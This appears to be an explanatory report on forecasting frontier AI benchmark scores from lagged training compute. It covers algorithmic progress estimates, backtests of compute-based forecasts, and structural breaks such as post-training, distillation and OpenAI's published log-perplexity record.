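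This is catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat what another developer has already done. Followers know the goal is achievable and can train small models on the outputs of larger ones. The first model to reach a given level of performance may also have used far more compute than it needed, which makes the later fall look steeper. These factors don't help a developer reach that level for the first time.

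| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3× | compute needed for a given loss, next-token training only, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6× | compute needed for a given capability, models at the capability frontier |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 9× | the same, models with the most efficient methods |
| MIRI researcher, 2025 | 16–60× | least compute needed to repeat a level already reached |

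The sixfold estimate is the closest match for forecasting the best score because it concerns frontier models and includes post-training. Threefold is a reasonable low estimate. The catch-up figures are better for forecasting when a smaller developer will reach today's frontier.

All these estimates assume that efficiency grows by the same factor at every scale of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on this. It finds that at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20 in total, much less than at larger scales. At 2023 levels of compute, it attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a log scale) to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between parameters and data. A steady annual rate may therefore average a few large jumps with long periods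 of slower progress, which would make it unreliable for any single year.

### A worked conversion

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 30% on a benchmark where random guessing scores 0%, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.2 to the log-odds of the score. The log-odds of 30% are −0.85. At 10²⁶ FLOP they rise to 0.35, which is a score of 59%.

If the developer trains the larger model a year later, and better methods triple effective compute each year, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The extra factor of three adds 1.2 × log₁₀ 3, or 0.57 log-odds units, and raises the score to 72%. If better methods instead multiply effective compute by six each year, they add 0.93 units and raise the score to 78%.

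Near the middle of the scale, a slope of 1.2 means a gain of about 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute, far more than Epoch AI's 12 or 17. A slope of 0.5 means a gain of about 12 points.

| Model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP | Slope of 1.2 | Slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same methods | 59% | 41% |
| One year of gains at 3× | 72% | 47% |
| One year of gains at 6× | 78% | 51% |

The choice of slope changes this forecast more than the choice between a threefold and a sixfold gain. But across the full range of Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate, from no gain to a fiftyfold gain, the forecast at the steeper slope would range from 59% to 92%.

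The slope has to come from models trained with similar methods. If it comes from a mixture of old and new models, part of the gain from better methods is already in the slope, and multiplying compute by g^Y counts that part twice. Slopes fitted within one model family avoid this problem, but few families include enough models to give a precise slope.

The period allowed for improvements in methods also has to match the time compute takes to grow. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes 17 months to grow tenfold. With 17 months of improvements instead of 12, the forecasts at the steeper slope become 76% and 84%.

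Better methods have their own lag, which is shorter for post-training than for next-token training. A forecaster who uses the same lag for compute and methods will tend to underestimate scores when post-training is improving unusually fast.

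## Testing the method on past data

A lag and a curve that fit past scores may still forecast badly, because the analyst chose them after seeing those scores. A backtest chooses them using only data from before a cutoff date, then compares the resulting forecast with later scores. It can also show whether using compute improves on a forecast based on dates alone, which matters because compute is much harder to track.

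### How a backtest works

1. Choose a past date, such as 30 June 2025, and remove everything published after it.
2. Choose the lag and fit the curve using only what remains.
3. Forecast the best score 6 and 12 months later, and record the errors.
4. Move the date forward by a quarter and repeat.

An analyst can easily include later information in the first step by accident. For example, the June 2025 data should include a model released in May 2025, but not a compute estimate that Epoch AI published that September. If the lag is shorter than the forecast period, the analyst also has to project compute, using only the June data.

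Past scores also change. METR (2026) increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of earlier models. The new estimates are probably better, but a backtest that simulates a forecast made in 2025 should use the old ones. The same applies to the ECI.

Analysts usually summarise the errors as a root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Errors of 2 and 10 points give an RMSE of 7.2, compared with a simple average of 6, because squaring gives large misses more weight. The outcome may also be uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Forecasts of 6 hours and 60 hours would both fall inside that interval.

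### Two simple rivals

An error of 5 points means little unless the analyst knows how well a simpler method would have done. One such method assumes that the best score won't change, and another extends the score's recent rise in a straight line.

In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points to the benchmark score 12 months later. Compute grows fivefold a year until the end of year 3, then doubles each year. The straight-line forecast repeats the previous year's rise, and the compute forecast uses the correct lag and curve.

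| Forecast made at the end of | Actual rise in the next 12 months | Error, no change | Error, straight line | Error, lagged compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 14 | −14 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 14 | −14 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 6 | −6 | +8 | 0 |
| Year 5 | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

Lagged compute beats "no change" every year, but so would almost any forecast of a rising series. It beats the straight line only once, in the year after the slowdown reaches the scores. A compute indicator is worth the trouble only if it beats the straight line, and the analyst can express the margin as

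**skill = 1 − (RMSE of compute forecast) / (RMSE of straight line)**

A skill of 0.2 means that compute reduces the error by 20%, and a negative skill means that it makes the forecast worse.

Real backtests mostly resemble years 2 and 3, because frontier compute has had few clear bends since 2020. They are also short. If an analyst starts with data from the first reasoning model in September 2024, uses a year of data for the first fit and makes a forecast every quarter, only two 12-month forecasts and four 6-month forecasts have outcomes by the end of 2026. Forecasts made a quarter apart also overlap. Two 12-month forecasts share nine months, so a surprise in those months adds error to both.

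### Compute against release date

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared training compute with release date as predictors of benchmark scores in a backtest of 38 models. They used each predictor in three ways. One method predicted the score directly with an S-curve. The other two first predicted an intermediate measure and then converted it into a score. The intermediate measure was either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or the first principal component of the benchmark scores, which is much like the general capability measure of Ruan and colleagues.

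The models were sorted by release date into four groups of about equal size. Each method was fitted to the first group and tested on the second, then fitted to the first two and tested on the third, and finally fitted to the first three and tested on the fourth. The errors below are for frontier models only, in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks. The skill column compares each method with forecasts based on release date.

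| Route to the score | RMSE from compute | RMSE from release date | Skill of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 | 0.05 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 | −1.07 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 | −0.28 |

Compute is marginally better on the direct route and clearly worse on the other two. This is disappointing, especially because the test gave each method the actual compute of the models it was forecasting, which a real forecaster would also have had to estimate.

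Release date probably predicts well because it reflects both growing compute and better methods. It only works for frontier models, since companies release small, weak models alongside their best ones. In a separate test on all the models, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores directly from each measure, and compute had an RMSE of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for release date.

The evidence is weak either way, because few of the 38 models were on the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues also defined the frontier separately for compute and for release date, so the two columns may not cover the same models. None of the methods included a lag, so the test doesn't show whether last year's compute would have predicted this year's scores.

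Pimpale and colleagues then forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test. They used release date and Elo, partly because developers no longer published compute for most frontier models. They made one forecast for a simple scaffold and another for the best scaffolds available. When they made the forecasts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the team's own scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

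Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best one (the paper's introduction gives 55% and 85%). OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 74.9% in August 2025, according to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution*, and Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The higher forecast was therefore about 4 to 6 points too high, even though Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too conservative. Assuming no change from 62.2% would have been about 19 points too low. The lower forecast is harder to judge because developers' published scores don't come from the same simple scaffold.

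The higher forecast was fairly accurate about the published score, but problems with the benchmark had made that score a poor measure of skill. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly could therefore have scored 84% or less. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores.

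### Testing a curve on later models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a compute curve on far more data, about 7,000 versions of open-weight models. For each benchmark, they estimated the 98th-percentile score among models with a given amount of training compute. They modeled this score as an S-curve in log compute, counting only the compute used to pretrain the original model.

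The 98th percentile is more stable than the highest score. One version of Llama 3.2-1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on a set of hard reasoning tasks called BBH, while the next best version scored 36%. A curve fitted to the highest scores would have followed this one suspicious model.

To fit the curve, Zhang and colleagues penalised each point a model scored above it 49 times as heavily as each point a model scored below it. This penalty, called the pinball loss, pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models lie above it. They grouped the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next, which gave three tests for each benchmark.

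The main measure is coverage error, which is the share of later models at or below the curve minus the intended 98%. If 200 models come out in the next period, about 4 should be above the curve. If 10 are above it, coverage is 95% and the coverage error is −3 percentage points, so the curve has become too low. If none are above it, the error is +2 points.

On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the error stayed within 2 points. The mean absolute error across all the tests was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat-line forecast that didn't use compute.

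These errors look smaller than they are because coverage can't exceed 100%, which limits the error to at most +2 points. A useless curve that predicted 100% for every model would have an error of exactly 2 points, slightly better than the S-curve's average. Its pinball loss would be much worse, at about 0.012 for models averaging 40%, compared with 0.0049 for the S-curve and 0.0062 for the flat line. Using compute reduced the pinball loss by about a fifth relative to the flat line.

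The models also provide less evidence about compute than their number suggests, because more than 600 of them were versions of Llama 3-8B, which all count as having the same training compute. Zhang and colleagues tested the curve only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so they didn't test predictions for models larger than any before them, which frontier forecasters need most. Owen's backtest is more relevant to those predictions.

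Mathematics was the main exception, with more later models than expected beating the curve on MATH Level 5, especially in the earliest test. Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. The old curves stayed above nearly all the new scores on the other benchmarks, but some new models beat the mathematics curve, mainly those with the most compute.

A curve that holds for three months at a time could still be badly out of date after two years, because small changes between periods can add up. In a separate analysis by model size, the 98th-percentile score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of that increase probably reflects extra compute, since newer models of the same size generally train on more text.

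### Trying many lags and curves

An analyst who tries many combinations of lag and curve will probably find one that does well by luck. Suppose the analyst tries three curves at each of seven lags, from 0 to 18 months in steps of three, for a total of 21 combinations. If none is really better than the straight line, and each independently has a 5% chance of looking significantly better, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%.

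The same search makes the forecast interval too narrow. Suppose all 21 combinations have a true RMSE of 6 points, and the backtest contains eight independent forecasts. The best combination will typically have a backtest RMSE of about 3.3 points. The analyst would then give a 90% interval of ±5.4 points when it should be ±9.9, and the narrower interval would contain the actual score only about 63% of the time.

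These calculations assume that the combinations are independent. Lags of 9 and 12 months give nearly the same forecasts when compute grows steadily, so the real effect is smaller, though not zero. Pimpale and colleagues' best RMSE of 8.2 points probably understates the forecast error somewhat, because it is the lowest of six.

Choosing the lag and curve afresh at each past date, as in step 2 of the procedure, solves much of the problem. The errors then reflect the occasional bad choice, and the analyst can base the interval on them. This doesn't work if the analyst runs the whole backtest several times with different rules and reports only the best run. To reduce this risk, the analyst can fix the rules in advance and keep the latest year of scores out of the search, then test on that year once, at the end.

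The analyst can also test fewer lags. Evidence on training and release times suggests a lag of 8 to 15 months from the start of training, so there is little reason to try lags of 0 or 3 months when compute is dated by the start of training. Averaging the forecasts from the remaining lags avoids having to choose one, and the differences between them show how much the forecast depends on the lag.

To test whether the best combination's result could be due to luck, the analyst can shuffle the quarterly growth rates of compute and repeat the entire search, say 1,000 times. Shuffling keeps the average growth rate but removes any real relationship in timing between compute and scores. If more than 50 of the shuffled searches find a combination that does at least as well as the best one on the real data, the result isn't significant at the 5% level. A simpler correction divides the 5% threshold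 by the number of combinations, which gives 0.24% for 21, but this is too strict when the combinations are so similar.

Zhang and colleagues handled a smaller version of this problem well. They fixed the two numerical settings of their fitting method throughout, then tried 20 combinations on two benchmarks. They reported that the results barely changed unless one setting was extreme.

### Benchmark scores and developers' own tasks

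A forecast can pass all these tests and still mislead people about what AI will be able to do at work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam argued that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate how well AI does on developers' real research tasks. He compared the two using the time horizon at an 80% success rate.

He estimated the benchmark-based horizon using a rule of thumb that METR's 80% time horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points. He estimated the real horizon from data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. The real horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates were roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times as long.

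Some of the difference arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, but that would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. METR (2026) warns that time horizons vary widely by type of task, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

A forecaster could correct a constant gap fairly easily by adding two years to the predicted date. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, which takes just under two years at 14 points a year. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If so, the forecaster would have to correct the growth rate as well.

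Searches found no direct rebuttal of Naam's post, but a good reply can be made from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks without help. The last two columns below are rough estimates, calculated by placing each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a log scale and assuming that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the log of task length.

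| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hour tasks | Success, 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly changes, as Naam found, but the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months. Its doubling time is about five months, not much longer than the four months implied by Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to time horizons. Agents seem to be getting much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. Whether real progress looks slow therefore depends largely on the success rate the analyst chooses.

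The calculation is rough, with only two data points for each month, and the 80% figures apply to tasks much shorter than those in the data. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Success rates in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models, so a different mix of tasks could easily change the average.

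Even if the growth rates are similar, the levels still differ. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was already more than five times the 50% horizon calculated here for OpenAI's agents in October. Naam is probably right that benchmark-based forecasts overstate what AI can do on these tasks, but his evidence that the gap is growing is weaker.

Agents that often fail can still speed up research if their work is quick to check. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR investigation which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, though Naam cites economists who find that higher spending could explain much of it. METR measured progress with a capability index, so its estimate doesn't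 establish how well AI does on real tasks.

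## Changes in architecture, data and training that break the lag

A forecast from lagged compute assumes that developers will keep turning compute into scores much as they did before. Between early 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's base models hardly improved at predicting text, but its finished models scored far higher on benchmarks because the company had changed what it did with them after pretraining. Econometricians call a lasting change like this a structural break. Forecasters can seldom predict one, but they may be able to recognise it early and work out which part of the forecast to correct.

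### How a break shows in forecast errors

The different kinds of break are easiest to tell apart in the straight-line relation between scores and lagged compute:

**S(t) = b + k log₁₀ C(t − L)**

A break can change the lag L, the level b or the slope k. A release pause lengthens L. A more efficient architecture raises b, so new models score above the old line by about the same amount whatever their size. A shortage of training text would lower k, so each further tenfold increase in compute would add fewer points.

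In the invented example below, the old relation has a lag of 12 months and a slope of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. The forecast rises by 14 points a year for two years, then by 6 points a year because compute growth has dropped from fivefold to twofold a year. The forecaster keeps using the old relation after the break, and the table shows how many points too low the forecast is.

| Months after the break | Level rises by 7 points | Lag shortens from 12 months to 6 | Slope rises from 20 points to 30 |
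|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 18 | 7 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 24 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| 30 | 7 | 3 | 15.5 |

A higher level and a shorter lag produce identical forecast errors for 18 months because compute is growing steadily. The errors differ only once compute growth slows, and by then the forecaster may have adjusted the wrong parameter. A forecaster who mistook the shorter lag for a higher level and added 7 points to b would forecast 4 points too high at month 24.

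The steeper slope is harder to notice at first because noise in the scores could easily produce an error of 3.5 points. But the error keeps growing. Breaks in the other direction make forecasts too high in much the same pattern, except that a frontier series can't fall. Instead, it stops rising for a while.

The coverage error from the backtests can warn a forecaster that the lag may no longer hold. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new kind of training or architecture would push more new models above their old curve than they intended. The error doesn't identify the cause, so the forecaster also has to know how each likely cause works.

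### Architectures that get more from each operation

A conventional neural network uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small part of the network, the router, selects a few of them for each token. The model can store far more information than a conventional one that takes the same compute to run, because it leaves most of its parameters unused for each token.

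Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them for each token, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). At six operations per active parameter, training takes 4.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An analyst who counted all the parameters would overestimate the compute 35-fold and greatly underestimate the model's efficiency.

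Microsoft used 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days. Each chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so at 25% utilisation the run took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly less than Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, a conventional model released more than two years earlier. If this rough estimate is about right, Microsoft's place near the frontier of pretraining (the next-token stage) is due much more to better methods than to a larger run.

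Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told employees on 15 October that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. Nobody outside the two companies can check this. A fourfold saving is plausible, though, since it equals about 9 months of progress at the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, or 15 months at their threefold estimate.

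The start-up Magic claims a far larger saving in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), where it reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. It then scaled up tenfold and, by its own account, clearly beat every public open-weight base model on tests of text prediction. If a frontier developer could get the same 50-fold saving, the gain would equal 2.4 years of compute growth at the recent rate, or about 20 points on GPQA Diamond at Epoch AI's slope.

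Moving a forecast by that much would be premature. Magic's result is self-reported, and a saving on loss might not carry over to benchmark scores or to much larger runs. Savings can also grow with scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found for the switch to transformers. When they do, the slope rises along with the level, and tests on small models understate the change's effect at the frontier.

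### Running out of text, or filtering it better

To use ten times as much compute, developers usually train a model with about three times as many parameters on about three times as much text. If they have no more useful text, they can only add parameters or train on the old text again.

Suppose half of the loss that training can remove comes from having too few parameters and half from having too little text. Suppose also that the first half is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.3, and the second to the number of tokens raised to the same power.

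| Increase in compute | Removable loss left, text grows too | Removable loss left, text fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 71% | 75% |
| 100-fold | 50% | 63% |
| 1,000-fold | 35% | 56% |

After the first tenfold increase in compute, the shortage makes a difference of only 4 percentage points, which an analyst could easily miss. After a thousandfold increase, the model with fixed text has made little more than two-thirds of the progress it would have made without the shortage. With text fixed, the loss can never fall below the half that comes from too little text. Running out of text therefore flattens the slope slightly at first and more as compute grows.

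The evidence that frontier developers have reached this point is thin. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* listed a possible shortage of good pretraining text among the things that might stop training compute from returning to its old growth rate.

Better filtering raises scores at a given amount of compute, mostly on benchmarks that resemble the text the developer keeps. A developer who removes spam and near-duplicates, and adds more code and mathematics, uses less compute on text that teaches the model nothing useful. A curve fitted to one mixture of text can therefore be badly wrong for another at the same compute, as Krajewski and colleagues' results on code and mathematics illustrate.

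### Inheriting ability from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn more from each token than it would from web text, because the teacher's answers are cleaner, often include the intermediate steps, and cover the skills the developer wants to train. The student also avoids most of the trial and error the teacher needed to find good answers.

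Whether the student's compute includes the teacher's is then a matter of definition. Suppose a teacher took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a student that matches it took 5 × 10²⁴. The student is a hundred times as efficient as the teacher if only its own compute counts, but slightly less efficient if the teacher's compute is included. Epoch AI raises this question about synthetic data from larger models and leaves it open. The answer should depend on the forecast. The student's own compute is the right figure for estimating when a small developer will catch up. To forecast the best score at the frontier, an analyst should include the teacher's compute, because somebody has to train the teacher first.

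With distillation, the lag also depends on which model's training it is measured from. If a developer finishes training a teacher model in January, generates training data with it until April, trains the student until July and releases the student in September, the lag is two months from the end of the student's training and eight from the end of the teacher's. An analyst who only sees released models would measure the two-month lag.

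It is hard to prove that a change in architecture, data or training broke the lag, even when there is reason to suspect it. Learning from other models' outputs may explain how Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with so little compute. DeepSeek reportedly produced the final version of V4 by training several specialist models with reinforcement learning and distilling them into one. An analyst who counted only the final run would miss the specialists' compute.

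Still, a developer can get high scores without distilling another company's model. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without distillation from third-party models, and reports 97.0% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. It also describes the model as competitive with others of its size on science and coding. Unusually high scores for a given amount of compute therefore aren't proof of distillation. However, Microsoft's statement covers only third-party models, so it doesn't rule out the use of material from Microsoft's own models.

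### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5

Reinforcement learning caused the best-documented break in the lag. Until 2024, according to Epoch AI, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made it worthwhile to scale up post-training. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

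In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer can reach the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, its largest model, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and compute. Reinforcement learning on a larger model needs slower, more expensive experiments and training tasks that take time to collect, and Anthropic's models were already ahead on coding. OpenAI instead post-trained a smaller model as far as it could and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI inferred much of this, since OpenAI has not published the compute for either model.

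A forecaster who relied on final-run compute would have expected GPT-5 to score lower than GPT-4.5, because its final run used less. A forecast based on total R&D compute would at least have gotten the direction right. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5's development as a whole probably used more compute than GPT-4.5's.

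The best models were also no longer the ones with the largest training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year, they would have become about 56 times larger over the same period. Llama 4 Behemoth used well over three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies. Pairing the largest run at each date with the best score would therefore have combined compute and scores from different models.

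The faster progress from scaling up post-training can't last indefinitely. When post-training takes 1% of the budget, tripling it raises the total cost by 2%, but when it takes half, tripling it doubles the total. According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would rise from a hundredth of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months, and after that it could grow only about as fast as the total. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that the growth couldn't continue for much more than a year. The break is therefore a temporary rise in slope that leaves the level permanently higher.

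Post-training is much more likely to break the lag on some benchmarks than on others. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the best post-trained models of similar compute. The base models scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but far below them on MATH Level 5 and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. If mathematics scores rise above the old curve while knowledge scores stay on it, post-training is the likely cause.

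Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. An evaluator can often raise a score by letting the model reason for longer. For example, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon jumped at a higher token limit. This involves no additional training, so C stays the same, and the score rises with practically no lag after the extra compute.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining

OpenAI's internal data give the clearest view of this break. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity, or average loss per token, of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the company measured this on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to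 solve open problems in mathematics.

Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.91 typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−0.91), or 40%. At 0.76, the probability is 47%. The difference compounds with each token, so a model at 0.76 gives a typical 100-token stretch of this code a probability about three million times as high as a model at 0.91 does.

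Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found little difference in log-perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Log-perplexity had dropped sharply by GPT-6.2, and it fell further with the next internal model. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

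Benchmark scores rose sharply during the flat stretch in training compute. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI measured 33% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and OpenAI reported 92.4% for GPT-5.2. The test set-ups differ, but not by enough to explain a 59-point gain. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain would have required about 90,000 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-5.2 also scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 a month earlier. In Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's reasoning models rose from 142.7 for o1 to 147.1 for o3 and 150 for GPT-5 within eight months.

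A two-step forecast, from compute to loss and then from loss to score, would have missed nearly all of this because the loss barely changed. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

His account also suggests that part of the apparent break is a very long lag. GPT-4 was already good at using written-out steps, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. The first, o1-preview, came out 18 months after GPT-4. So some of the ability GPT-4 gained in pretraining showed up in benchmark scores only after OpenAI learned to draw it out, much later than any lag based on training and release times would predict.

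The next break came in 2026, in pretraining. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, though AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. A forecaster who concluded from the flat stretch in late 2025 that useful text had run out, or that pretraining no longer mattered, would have made forecasts that were too low within a year. The improvement fits Epoch AI's expectation that OpenAI would return to larger runs after GPT-5, but doesn't confirm it, because better methods also lower log-perplexity.

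The only outside comparison comes from Microsoft, which, with OpenAI's permission, tested the base model that Exame calls MAI-Base-2 on the same code. Mowshowitz quotes Suleyman's announcement that the result was 0.819, "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman had made a stronger claim to employees a month earlier.

| Base model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
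|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4 (Mowshowitz's reading) | about 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

### How far to trust the record

OpenAI chose private code partly to keep the test out of the training data. According to an account of the GPT-4.5 project by Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools, public tests had become unreliable because their questions, or close variants, often appeared in training data. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement without OpenAI's permission. Code is also only one kind of text, so if OpenAI had put more code into its training mixture in 2026, loss on code would have fallen faster than general ability rose.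 Pachocki accepts that code is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on, and says he published these figures because the company relies on them most. Publishing the same series for general text would help show whether loss on code tracks general ability.

A change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, could have distorted the flat stretch. OpenAI switched tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokeniser splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's total loss on it is 910, or 0.91 per token. If the new tokeniser splits the same passage into 950 tokens, an equally good model would have the same total loss but a loss of 0.96 per token. A newer model with a loss of 0.91 per token would have a total loss of about 865, which is 5% better, but an uncorrected graph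 would show no improvement.

Suleyman suggests using bits per byte in future comparisons between companies. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser. His own figure doesn't need this correction because Microsoft's model uses OpenAI's tokeniser. The tokeniser switch can't explain the 2026 improvement either, unless OpenAI has changed tokenisers again since GPT-4o.

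According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small. An unrepresentative sample is probably a bigger risk than sampling error, since the set may contain a few projects or styles that newer models happen to handle well. If the per-token difference in loss between two models has a standard deviation of 1, a test with 100,000 independent tokens gives the average difference a standard error of 0.003. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but even 1,000 independent observations would give a standard error of 0.03, a fifth of the drop from 0.91 to 0.76.

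The unknown floor on log-perplexity matters most for forecasting. Even a perfect model couldn't predict every token, so log-perplexity can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. The floor is γ in the earlier scaling law, loss = γ + αC^(−β). The table below gives the effective compute needed to lower log-perplexity from 0.91 to 0.76, assuming for illustration that β is 0.15.

| Floor γ | Loss above the floor, before and after | Increase in effective compute |
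|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 to 0.56 | about 5-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.51 to 0.36 | about 10-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.16 | about 80-fold |

The same drop could therefore represent one year of ordinary progress or several. The graph will flatten as models approach the floor, even if they keep improving. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A forecaster who extended the line would then underestimate scores.

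According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the whole graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible. The flat stretch is more likely to be an artefact than the rest, because the tokeniser changed during it. Microsoft's result is some evidence that low values aren't specific to OpenAI's training data, but it can't be used to detect a flaw in the test, since both companies used the same code.

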